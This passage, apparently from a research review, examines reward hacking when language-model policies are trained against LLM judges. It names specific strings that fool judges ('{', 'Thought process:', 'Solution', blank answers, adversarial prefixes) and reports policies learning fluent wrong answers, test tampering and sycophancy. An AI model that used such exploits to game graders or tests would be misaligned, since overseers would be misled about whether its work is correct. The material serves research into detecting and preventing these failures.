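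Speed is harder to explain. One theory is that it depends on the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's, so a judge far ahead of its policy should hold out longer. Wang defined the gap as

gap = logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), and chose two comparisons in advance to test the theory. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a gap of 2.40. The larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 1.49, so the theory predicts that its judge would give way first or at about the same time. Instead, the judge with the larger gap reached a depth of 0.5 in about 26 steps, and the other took about 90. The second comparison also went against the theory.

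Those results favour the view that the judge's own quality determines how quickly exploitation proceeds, but they can't establish it. The study has only two policies, and for each the gap is logit(AUC) minus a constant, so for a given policy, a better judge always has a larger gap. Over all 12 pairings, the time to reach a depth of 0.3 had a rank correlation of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap. The interval for the difference between these correlations runs from 0.00 to 0.91, and neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

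The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than their policies, the case that matters most for supervising strong models. The only judge smaller than its policy, Qwen3-0.6B, was hardly weaker, solving 58.5% of the problems against the policy's 61%. It also came from a different model generation and used a different prompt format. Testing several more policies, some clearly stronger than their judges, would help separate the two explanations.

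### A model that judges its own answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found similar errors when the policy was its own judge. In each round, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

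The model had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate for the 4-billion-parameter model's test-set answers had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 0.20. As a control, Zhou rewarded exact matches with the correct answer instead. This raised accuracy by 0.03 and did not inflate the judge's acceptance rate.

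The low accuracy matters because it limits how large the gap between acceptance and accuracy can become. A judge accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones, so

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR

which can't exceed 1 − accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.2 the limit is about 0.8, and Zhou observed a gap of 0.735. When the model could reason freely, it started at an accuracy of 0.84 and the gap was only 0.086. Strong policies are therefore fairly safe on easy tasks, but the room for exploitation returns on any task where they often fail.

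The errors also fooled judges that had played no part in training. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the policy's wrong answers before self-play and 57% after it. Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% before and 92% after. Even when Zhou required the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong answers passed in the most favourable of three seeds, and 65% passed on average. In Wang's experiments, however, wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge.

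The 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge could solve 93% of the problems, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of ability. If it had solved each problem independently and compared the results, it could have accepted a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, at most 7% of the time. With a prompt to recompute the answer, its false positive rate was still 72%. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before using the proposed one, the rate fell to 1.2%. Seeing a finished solution evidently influenced the judge's own calculation.

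As in the runs by Li and colleagues, the outcome varied by chance. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of the runs, acceptance rose without any gain in accuracy, and the other two showed no sign of exploitation.

### Empty strings and fluent errors

The policies in these studies learned two very different kinds of exploit.

| Training runs | Judge saw a reference | What the policy learned |
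|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Openers with no solution |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Mostly empty responses |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes | Single symbols and gibberish |
| Wang | No | Fluent wrong solutions |
| Zhou | No | Tidy answers with wrong arithmetic |

The reference answer probably explains much of this pattern. A judge given 41 as the reference can easily reject 31, so ordinary mistakes rarely earn a reward, and the policy gains more from responses that disrupt the comparison itself. Without a reference, the judge can rely only on how plausible the solution is, and plausible mistakes are already common before training. About 78% of the training responses from Wang's smaller policy were wrong at the start, and Wang's weakest Qwen judge accepted 45% of wrong answers. Roughly a third of all responses were therefore false positives from the beginning, so the policy could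 earn rewards without producing anything unusual.

Training length may also matter. Wang's runs produced between 9,600 and 16,000 responses each, while Huang and colleagues had collected millions before their policy's exploit took over. In a longer run without a reference, Wang's policies might eventually have found empty strings too. Wang's judges would have rewarded some movement in that direction, since one of them accepted 97% of the larger policy's wrong answers that were cut off at the length limit. Nobody has yet trained the same policy against the same judge with and without the reference.

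Requiring a minimum length would stop "{" and "Thought Process:", but not long gibberish. Requiring a final number would stop both of those strings and most gibberish. Neither rule would stop the solution ending in 31, which has the right format and sensible steps.

Monitoring response length can reveal some judge exploits but miss others. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw was obvious from response length. In Wang's runs with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, however, wrong answers that the judge accepted averaged 124 tokens and those it rejected averaged 146, a difference unlikely to raise suspicion.

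Policies can also exploit judges with fluent text outside arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a weak judge graded medical answers with rubrics. Among the criteria that the judge newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

### How far to trust the gold scores

Only a better check than the judge can reveal fluent errors, and the gold checkers in these studies also make mistakes. Wang used an answer parser that at first looked for the number after four hash marks. When some policies stopped writing the marks, the parser counted their correct answers as wrong, so Wang replaced it with a version that could fall back on the last number in the response. In a later reading of 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the parser had marked wrong, 17 turned out to be correct. One of them ended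 "240 oysters in 2 hours", and the parser had extracted the 2. Twelve of the 17 came from the pairing of the larger policy with the best judge, and correcting for such errors lowers that pairing's depth from 0.41 to 0.37.

Huang and colleagues relied on GPT-4o, which agrees well with people on ordinary responses but accepts some master keys. If it also accepted some of the symbols and gibberish, the true gap was larger than the one they measured, so the exploitation they found is real. The runs that looked clean are less certain because GPT-4o and the training judge could share a weakness, though the high benchmark scores in those runs are some evidence that they were clean.

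A gold judge, whose verdicts are treated as correct, is least reliable for open-ended work. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict also learned to fool the gold judge, reaching an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark. Zhou's check is much more reliable because GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so a wrong one is easy to identify.

The experiments are also small. The policies had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, far below current frontier models, and most came from the Qwen family, as they did in 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed. Each of Huang and colleagues' runs used 32 GPUs for about three days, which makes repetition expensive. Their tables give one run per setting. Because about half of identical runs collapsed in one experiment and three out of five in another, a single run can easily make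 a vulnerable judge look safe.

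## Predicting which flaw a policy exploits first

In the training runs, the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier but not DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the less accurate model it was built from. Static tests don't explain the difference, because the original model accepted symbols almost as often as R1-Distill-Verifier and gibberish about twice as often (20.8% against 10.6%). The policy's weakness, which Huang and colleagues suggested as the reason, can't be the whole explanation, because a policy of the same strength exploited R1-Distill-Verifier.

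Static tests measure what a judge accepts but not what the policy writes. Lyu and colleagues measured both before training and used the results to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first.

### Counting the rewards a flaw can earn

Suppose a policy writes N responses per training step and produces a certain pattern with propensity p. On average, N × p responses per step contain the pattern, and the judge accepts a share of them equal to its FPR for that pattern. Therefore

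expected rewards per step = N × p × FPR

A pattern's exposure is p × FPR. N is the same for every pattern in a run, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

One of the policies in the study wrote a false claim of authority (an "adversarial prefix") in 2.13% of its responses, and its judge accepted this string on 61% of problems. With 256 responses per step, the string should earn 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3 rewards per step. The same judge accepted an "answer explanation" on 90% of problems, but the policy wrote one in only 0.59% of responses, which gives about 1.4 rewards per step. The judge's worse flaw therefore has less than half the exposure. In training, the policy exploited the adversarial prefix first. (The exposures below are all in expected rewards per step.)

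If a pattern needs roughly R rewards to become established, the formula also suggests that exploitation should begin after about R / (N × p × FPR) steps, so doubling the exposure should halve the number of steps.

### Seeding patterns into the policy

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The policy's 174,760 responses contained only 19 examples of the 14 patterns in their audit, so even a judge that accepted every one would have given about 0.03 rewards per step for them.

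The team therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the 14 strings. Each string replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the answers (6, 24 or 80 examples). The team made three versions of the policy, and each string replaced a different share of the answers in each version. A string's FPR with a given judge stayed the same across the versions while its propensity changed, so the team could separate the effects of the two.

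Before training, the team estimated each propensity from 4,000 responses and each FPR from 471 problems, and recorded the exposures. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A gold checker based on Math-Verify, hidden from the policy, identified the wrong answers. It matched a blind hand check on 195 of 200 responses.

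Every ten steps, the policy answered each of 100 evaluation problems twice. The team counted a pattern as exploited when the share of all answers that contained it and were wrong but accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

There were 36 main runs. Twenty-four combined four judges with the three versions of the policy and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine used three other judges on hard problems, to test whether the predictions carried over. The last three were controls with an unseeded policy.

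### How well exposure predicted the first exploit

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 33 seeded runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the one with the highest exposure. In five of those runs, that pattern had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity.

| Score | Correct first pattern, out of 12 runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| FPR alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |
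| Judge's accuracy on ordinary responses | Not applicable | 0.379 |

The AUROC (the AUC of the previous section) measures how well a score ranks exploited patterns above unexploited ones in the 24 runs with the first four judges. FPR alone does well, presumably because the judges almost never accept many of the patterns, so those are easy to rule out. Exposure is more useful for choosing among the patterns that a judge does accept. Accuracy has an AUROC below 0.5, the level of guessing, because the team scored less accurate judges as riskier and the policy tended to exploit the more accurate ones.

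Exploitation occurred in five of the nine runs that used the further judges, and exposure also predicted the first exploit in all five. In the runs with the first four judges, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 had taken hold. The team could correctly tell whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs by using that level as a threshold. One of the further judges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepts essentially only "{". The team predicted no exploitation for the version of the policy with the lowest dose of that string, and none occurred.

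These results also suggest an answer to the puzzle. Huang and colleagues averaged their figures for symbols over several strings, and the two judges differ much more on "{" alone (63% against 13%). With the original judge, only one version of Lyu and colleagues' policy had a highest exposure above 1.92, and it was also the only version to exploit that judge. The same may have happened with Huang and colleagues' larger policy, but nobody measured how often that policy wrote "{" before training. The explanation also doesn't cover the gibberish, which the original judge accepted more often.

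The 12 successes are weaker evidence than 12 independent runs would be, because they come from only three starting policies. The seeding was also heavy, with the strings making up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples.

### Tests with fewer seeded examples

The team addressed both problems with six more runs, each starting from a newly fine-tuned policy with only two seeded patterns. Together, the two patterns made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. *Countdown-Code* (2026) had already shown that even a smaller share can strongly affect later reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of its roughly 15,600 fine-tuning samples contained reward hacking.

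Lyu and colleagues chose three pairs for which exposure would give a different prediction than FPR or propensity alone. They ran each pair twice, and the table shows the first run.

| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | FPR | Exposure | Predicted onset | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Adversarial prefix | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 82 | Step 60 |
| | Answer explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | | None |
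| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 62 | Step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Answer explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 84 | Step 60 |
| | False system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | | None |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure. FPR alone would have predicted the wrong pattern for the first two pairs, and propensity alone for the third. These runs don't show whether exposure can predict the order when two patterns have similar exposure, because the higher exposure was always more than twice the lower one. The team had required a clear gap before training, and it dropped another pair because it couldn't reliably tell from the measurements which pattern each score predicted.

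The predicted onsets come from a curve that the team fitted to the main runs:

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

The exponent is close to 1, as expected if onset takes a fixed number of rewards. In the main runs, patterns collected between 234 and 804 rewards before onset. The number varies partly because a pattern earns rewards faster as training reinforces it.

All six new onsets fell within the 90% prediction intervals, but those intervals were wide (steps 44 to 153 for the first row of the table). Every onset also came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. Exposure therefore predicts which pattern will come first better than it predicts when it will start.

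### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

Twelve pairs of runs differed only in problem difficulty. Before fine-tuning, the policy solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 failed to take hold on easy problems. The judges accepted 14.7% of responses containing the patterns on both sets, so stricter judging on the easy problems doesn't explain the difference.

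The difference comes from the advantage in GRPO. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems, which gave an accepted exploit an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67% of responses, most of them correct, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

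Training reinforces an exploit, on average, only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses, because each rejection gives the exploit a negative advantage. Suppose the judge accepts a string 61% of the time. On hard problems, where the judge accepts about 20% of all responses, writing the string earns much more reward than trying to solve the problem. On easy problems, where the judge accepts about 64%, the string earns slightly less than an ordinary attempt, so training should make it rarer.

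Lyu and colleagues built this comparison into a second score:

p × (FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

where q₀ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the judge accepts. This score also picked the correct first pattern in all 12 main runs and all six later ones, and it raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993. Most of the improvement came from the easy problems, where exposure had rated harmless patterns as dangerous.

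One weakness of the comparison is that the hard and easy problems differed in source as well as difficulty. Acceptance rates differed by a similar amount among problems from a single source, but the team didn't train on such a set.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports an apparently conflicting result, that very easy tasks also encourage exploitation. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote short texts under rules about wording and sentence length, and any text containing "silver" earned a hidden part of the reward. The word appeared in half of the responses after 38 training steps when the model had to satisfy all the rules at once, which it almost never managed. It took 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, and 58 or 77 when the model could improve gradually.

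The difference in rewards probably explains the conflict. Prime Intellect added the bonus for "silver" to the reward for following the rules, so a text that already followed the rules could still get a higher reward. With a judge that gives only 0 or 1, an exploit can't raise the reward of a policy that already solves the problem.

### Blocking one pattern

Lyu and colleagues also repeated four of the runs on hard problems with an added rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might do after discovering a flaw. They chose runs in which exposure and FPR gave different predictions once that pattern was rejected. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while FPR alone did so in none.

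In two runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, and the policy exploited a different one with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

Exposure failed in one of these last two runs, where it ranked a false system message first. The judge accepted that string on 30% of problems, compared with 26% of ordinary responses, so the string had almost no average advantage and never became common in the policy's responses. The policy instead exploited an adversarial prefix, which exposure ranked third and the score based on advantage ranked second.

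### How a second pattern can replace the first

In six runs, the policy later exploited another pattern. In the run with "{" and "Thought process:" in the table above, it began exploiting the two patterns ten steps apart, while in the repeat it began at steps 40 and 170. By step 300, "Thought process:" had replaced "{" in both runs.

The later pattern had the higher false-positive rate (FPR) in all six cases. At the start of a run on hard problems, most attempts in a typical group fail, and the judge accepts only about one response in five. It accepts "{" far more often (69%), and "Thought process:" more often still (86%). The policy writes "{" more often than "Thought process:", so "{" is rewarded more often and spreads first. Once "{" fills most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches 69%. Another "{" then has almost no advantage over its group on average, but "Thought process:"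 still does.

A pattern with a higher false positive rate (FPR) can displace the first exploit only if the policy still writes that pattern occasionally. In one run with the adversarial prefix and the answer explanation, the explanation had the higher FPR but had disappeared from the policy's responses, so the policy kept using the prefix. In the repeat, the explanation remained in the responses and replaced the prefix. Exposure at the start therefore predicts the first exploit, while the final one also depends on which patterns remain and on their FPRs.

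Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, derived a similar condition for a tiny model that learns single-digit multiplication. Under simplifying assumptions, a wrong answer tends to spread if it is accepted on a weighted share of prompts that exceeds the model's overall pass rate. The pass rate rises during training, so a wrong answer can spread early and decline later.

### Rare patterns without seeding

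None of the three unseeded controls showed exploitation within 300 steps. In another check with R1-Distill-Verifier, only five of the unseeded policy's 76,800 responses contained any of the patterns, and exploitation again did not develop. The seeded runs therefore show that raising a policy's propensity to write a pattern can cause exploitation, but they don't show how a policy first comes to write it.

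The controls also do not show that unseeded policies are safe. Huang and colleagues' policies needed no seeding, and their runs were far larger. If these policies wrote such patterns as rarely as Lyu and colleagues' policy did, a run with 8,192 responses per step would still have contained about one per step, or about 400 by the time the reward surged. The comparison is rough because the policies differ and each reward probably counts for less in a larger batch. Gupta and Joshi list another unseeded case, in which two of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* learned to exploit a flaw in the test code through reinforcement learning alone.

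Prime Intellect measured the effect of rarity more directly by asking the Llama model for a story about an ancient forest and rewarding one hidden word at a time.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach half of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
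| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% of stories by step 100 and was still spreading. Prime Intellect concludes that no pattern is too rare to exploit. This goes beyond the evidence, because "Tuesday" was about 15 times as frequent as all 14 patterns combined in Lyu and colleagues' unseeded policy. The shares in the table are all multiples of 1/640, so the three rarest words probably occurred only one, two and three times.

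Very rare propensities are hard to measure. If a pattern doesn't appear in 4,000 responses, its propensity is probably below 0.075%, which would give an exposure of at most 0.19 in Lyu and colleagues' runs. That was low enough to rule out the pattern over 300 steps, but the same limit on propensity might not rule it out in a run with millions of responses.

EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to estimate such propensities without enormous samples. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text that encouraged an exploit, counted how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude, because most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that never mentioned cheating, unlike the text the researchers supplied. The trend in the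 estimates did predict which exploits would become common, though the test was easy and used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

### Other influences on timing

A pattern's initial frequency matters less across different training set-ups. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs in which Qwen3 models learned to solve programming problems with a known loophole in the tests. Some policies that exploited the loophole more often at the start took longer to exploit it in half of their responses. Prompt order, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate all changed the timing.

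The time to onset also depended on chance. When the team used five runs to predict the median onset of five others with identical settings, the average error was 24%. A simulator they had fitted to runs of a smaller model reduced the error to 11% and helped them find prompt orders that roughly doubled the time to onset.

These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns competing within a single run, under the same settings. However, a simple count of rewards does not fully explain one finding. In one of the two programming environments, incorrect programs that happened to pass the visible tests were common at first, but the policies ended up writing programs with the expected outputs written into them, which had initially been much rarer.

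A pattern can also spread because it often appears in good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases, such as a bonus for particular words, to judges that score open-ended answers. Early in training, they measured how strongly each rewarded feature was associated with task success, using an odds ratio in which 1 means no association. The two features with ratios just above 1 took hold by step 116, while the two with ratios below 0.6 took hold only after step 450.

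This agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that the outcome for planted trigger phrases depended on both the phrase's initial frequency and its association with correct answers. That association hardly matters for Lyu and colleagues' patterns, because none of them contains a solution. It would matter for a judge that favours confident language or a certain layout, because both good and bad answers can have these features.

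Exposure is also harder to measure when an exploit has no fixed wording. Lyu and colleagues seeded the same strings they had tested on the judges, so they knew the judges' false-positive rate (FPR) on what the policy would write. The FPR of a single variant can differ from its pattern's average by as much as 67 percentage points. Exposure to fluent wrong solutions is even harder to measure. A larger policy might also find patterns outside the 14 in the study, and the study's detectors would not recognise them.

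## How a flaw in one grader spreads across tasks

An exploit can appear on many tasks for two reasons. The tasks may share a grader that accepts the same string, or "master key", on all of them, or a policy may learn to exploit one grader and carry the habit over to tasks with different graders. Static tests cover shared graders in detail, but few training experiments do. Training experiments have shown habits carrying over between graders, but the exploits in them look little like master keys.

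### The same string on five sets of questions

Zhao and colleagues ran their master-key tests on five sets of questions, so the results can be compared to see how far a single flaw reaches. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the judge accepted the string.

| Judge | String | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | "Solution" | 69.2 | 72.8 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 90.9 |
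| Llama-3-70B | Blank space | 76.8 | 82.9 | 88.5 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Blank space | 49.7 | 57.2 | 89.0 | 70.0 | 17.9 |
| General-Verifier | Blank space | 26.7 | 28.6 | 53.4 | 66.8 | 50.5 |
| General-Verifier | "Thought process:" | 17.3 | 26.7 | 37.9 | 55.2 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 23.8 | 38.8 | 53.6 | 42.6 | 15.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Blank space | 0.0 | 3.9 | 14.8 | 57.7 | 56.2 |

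The flaws in the first two rows are nearly universal. A policy that wrote only "Solution" would earn reward from Qwen2.5-72B on more than two thirds of the questions in every set. The other flaws depend on the task. Claude 4 never accepted a blank answer on the multi-subject questions but accepted one on more than half of the MATH questions. A developer who audited Claude 4 on the multi-subject questions and then used it to grade mathematics would have missed the flaw.

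How far a flaw spreads across tasks depends on the input as well as the judge. Qwen2.5-72B accepts "Solution" almost everywhere, but its acceptance rate for a blank response ranges from 18% to 89% depending on the benchmark. Question difficulty has no consistent effect on these rates. Moving from GSM8K to the much harder AIME lowers Qwen2.5-72B's rate for the blank response by 71 percentage points but raises General-Verifier's rate for "Thought process:" by 49.

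Zhao and colleagues ran the judges at a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness from a judge's output. The 69% acceptance rate on the 6,000 multi-subject questions therefore means that "Solution" should work every time on about 4,150 of them and never on the rest. A policy that can't distinguish the two groups would still have about a 69% chance of being rewarded for answering "Solution" to any one of these questions.

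Less bizarre errors also recur across subjects. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the source of the medical run in which a weak judge's errors grew, used the same two judges for science questions. With the stronger judge, 15% to 21% of newly credited criteria were credited wrongly in medicine and 19% to 28% in science. In medicine, the weaker judge's errors grew similarly for policies of three different sizes.

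### An illustration with ten families of tasks

Suppose a training run covers ten task families in equal shares and produces 256 responses per step. The policy writes a certain string in 2% of its responses, and a flawed grader accepts it 60% of the time. The table compares the effect of this flaw when the grader scores all ten families and when it scores only one. The figures are invented for illustration, but 400 rewards is within the range that Lyu and colleagues observed before exploitation set in.

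| | All ten families | One family |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per step that the flawed grader scores | 256 | 25.6 |
| Expected rewards per step for the string | 3.1 | 0.31 |
| Steps needed to collect 400 rewards | 130 | 1,300 |

Over the full range of 234 to 804 rewards, exploitation would begin after about 76 to 262 steps for the shared flaw and 760 to 2,600 steps for the isolated one. A 300-step run would therefore be long enough for exploitation of the shared flaw to begin, but not the isolated one.

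The calculation assumes that the policy writes the string equally often in every family. If it instead wrote the string in 20% of responses in the family with the flawed grader and nowhere else, the isolated flaw would earn as many rewards as the shared one. This is plausible, because a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." probably comes up more in mathematics than in history.

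It also assumes that the string doesn't become more common before onset. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, the first patterns to take hold were rewarded at 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting rate. Doubling the rate in both columns would halve the time in each and leave the ratio at ten.

Counting rewards leaves out rejections, which matter more. Suppose that the graders accept 20% of the policy's ordinary responses. Under GRPO, a string with a 60% acceptance rate then has an average advantage of about +1.0, and a string that the grader always rejects has one of −0.5. If the policy can't learn to use the string selectively, a flaw in one family gives an average over all ten of

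0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35

Training would make the string rarer, and exploitation might never begin. The average is positive only if at least four of the ten families share the flaw. The estimate of 1,300 steps therefore applies to a policy that can learn to write the string in one family and avoid it in the others.

### Shared and scattered errors in a tiny model

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues tested this directly on a very small scale. Their policy, a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, learned the 64 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each question, the grader accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong two-digit answer. The team varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, while the number of errors in the grader stayed the same.

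Before reinforcement learning, false positives made up about 13% of the policy's rewarded responses, averaged over the questions. The table shows the mean change in this share during training, in percentage points, over ten runs. Adam is a standard optimiser.

| Training method | A different wrong answer for each question | The same wrong answer for all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, smaller steps | −10.4 | +2.8 |
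| Adam, larger steps | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | −10.3 | +66.3 |

Training mostly removed the scattered errors but strongly amplified the shared one in two of the three set-ups. With smaller steps, the final share of false positives from the shared error ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs, with a median slightly below the starting level.

To check that the effect came from training one model on all the questions, the team gave each question its own copy of the model. Sharing the wrong answer then made almost no difference, and the copies were still 95.9% accurate when all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer. In a single model, training on a question that accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on other questions, while training on a question that rejects it makes it less likely.

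A flaw that affected only some questions had a weaker effect than their share might suggest. In a further experiment, the starting model wrote one wrong answer about equally often on every question. Even when the grader accepted this answer on half of the questions, training with smaller steps suppressed it, because the policy was learning the correct answers and the rejections on the other half outweighed the rewards. On tasks that a policy can't learn, its pass rate would stay low, and a flaw affecting fewer tasks might be enough to reinforce the wrong answer.

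The team also compared two repairs to a grader that accepted a wrong answer shared across questions and a separate wrong answer for each question. Both repairs removed the same number of errors, but removing the shared answer left the policy with 98.7% accuracy, against 90.9% for removing all the separate ones. With larger steps, the average gap was 38 points.

These results support the idea that a flaw is more dangerous when tasks share it, but the researchers planted the errors and taught them to the model before reinforcement learning. Scattering the errors helped only with some optimiser settings. With Adam at the two largest step sizes, training amplified scattered errors too, and accuracy collapsed.

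Li and colleagues suggest that experiments with language models could disagree because they differ in how widely a grader's errors are shared across problems. The weak code tests that Zhang studied accept different wrong programs for each problem, and exploitation didn't grow. In *Countdown-Code*, by contrast, a prompt for Python problems gives the policy the solution and test files and asks for edited versions of both. A policy that learns to weaken the tests can use the same trick on every problem. No one has measured how widely the errors are shared in either setting, so this remains a hypothesis.

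No published experiment appears to compare training a language model on many tasks under one judge with the same training under many judges. The claim that a shared judge makes exploitation spread faster is therefore based on static tests across tasks, training runs on one kind of task, and this result from a tiny model. Replacing one judge with ten wouldn't be a clean test, because different judges can share a weakness. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, for example, both accept "Solution" as an answer to almost 90% of MATH questions. The experimenter would have to choose judges with different weaknesses and similar overall error rates.

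### What a policy carries to new questions

How far a flaw spreads also depends on whether the policy learns something it can reuse on questions outside its training set. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined this in 814 training runs. Their policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered short factual questions from memory. An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Each run trained a policy on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others. Most judges had no reference answer.

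Rewards for particular wrong answers hardly spread to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. Another experiment used a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern for the policy to learn. By the end of training, it accepted 83% to 85% of its policy's wrong answers on the training questions but 35% to 36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

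The form of an answer did spread to new questions. When the grader rewarded long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Master keys are an extreme example of a form that spreads, and the collapsed policy that Zhao and colleagues observed used the same one on almost all new questions.

A judge's errors about one kind of question can spread too, even from very few examples. Yue and Vance made some judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. One of these judges rejected 11 of Llama's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously known, none of which were in the training set. It still answered almost all questions about the capitals of present-day states.

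To confirm the cause, the team built a grader from another judge's recorded rejections and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | New former-state capitals refused by Llama | By Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four verdicts among 750 questions were enough to make Llama stop answering most questions in a category. The policies' refusal rates also differed more between categories than the judges' error rates did. A strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states, while the Llama policy trained with that judge refused 89% and 5% of the questions, respectively. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the refusals, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

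By refusing, the policy avoided false negatives and collected the safe half point, which isn't strictly reward exploitation. It usually gave the right capital when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". But the result shows that a policy can recognise one kind of question and change its behaviour only there. It could likewise exploit a false positive that a judge produces in only one subject. The policy would then avoid most of the rejections that discouraged exploiting an isolated flaw in the ten-family illustration.

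Averages can hide this sort of change. Per 100 new questions, policies trained with the strict judges refused to give 25.5 known answers, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections that made them abstain equally often. Only a breakdown by kind of question revealed the missing category.

### When the grader changes

A string that earns reward from one judge may or may not work on another. A policy that had learned to write "Solution" for Qwen2.5-72B would get the same reward from Llama-3-70B on MATH, but General-Verifier accepts that word on only 0.6% of the same questions. An answer parser would almost always reject it. To exploit graders that reject the string, the policy would have to learn something more general, such as looking for whatever the new grader accepts.

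The clearest figures on this come from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained a policy, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a reward model while avoiding detection by a second model, the Auditor. They then measured sycophancy, here the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming, which includes writing the expected outputs into a program and tampering with its tests.

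| Training | Behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code gaming only | Sycophancy | 36.2% | 58.7% |
| Sycophancy only | Code gaming | 4.2% | 28.3% |

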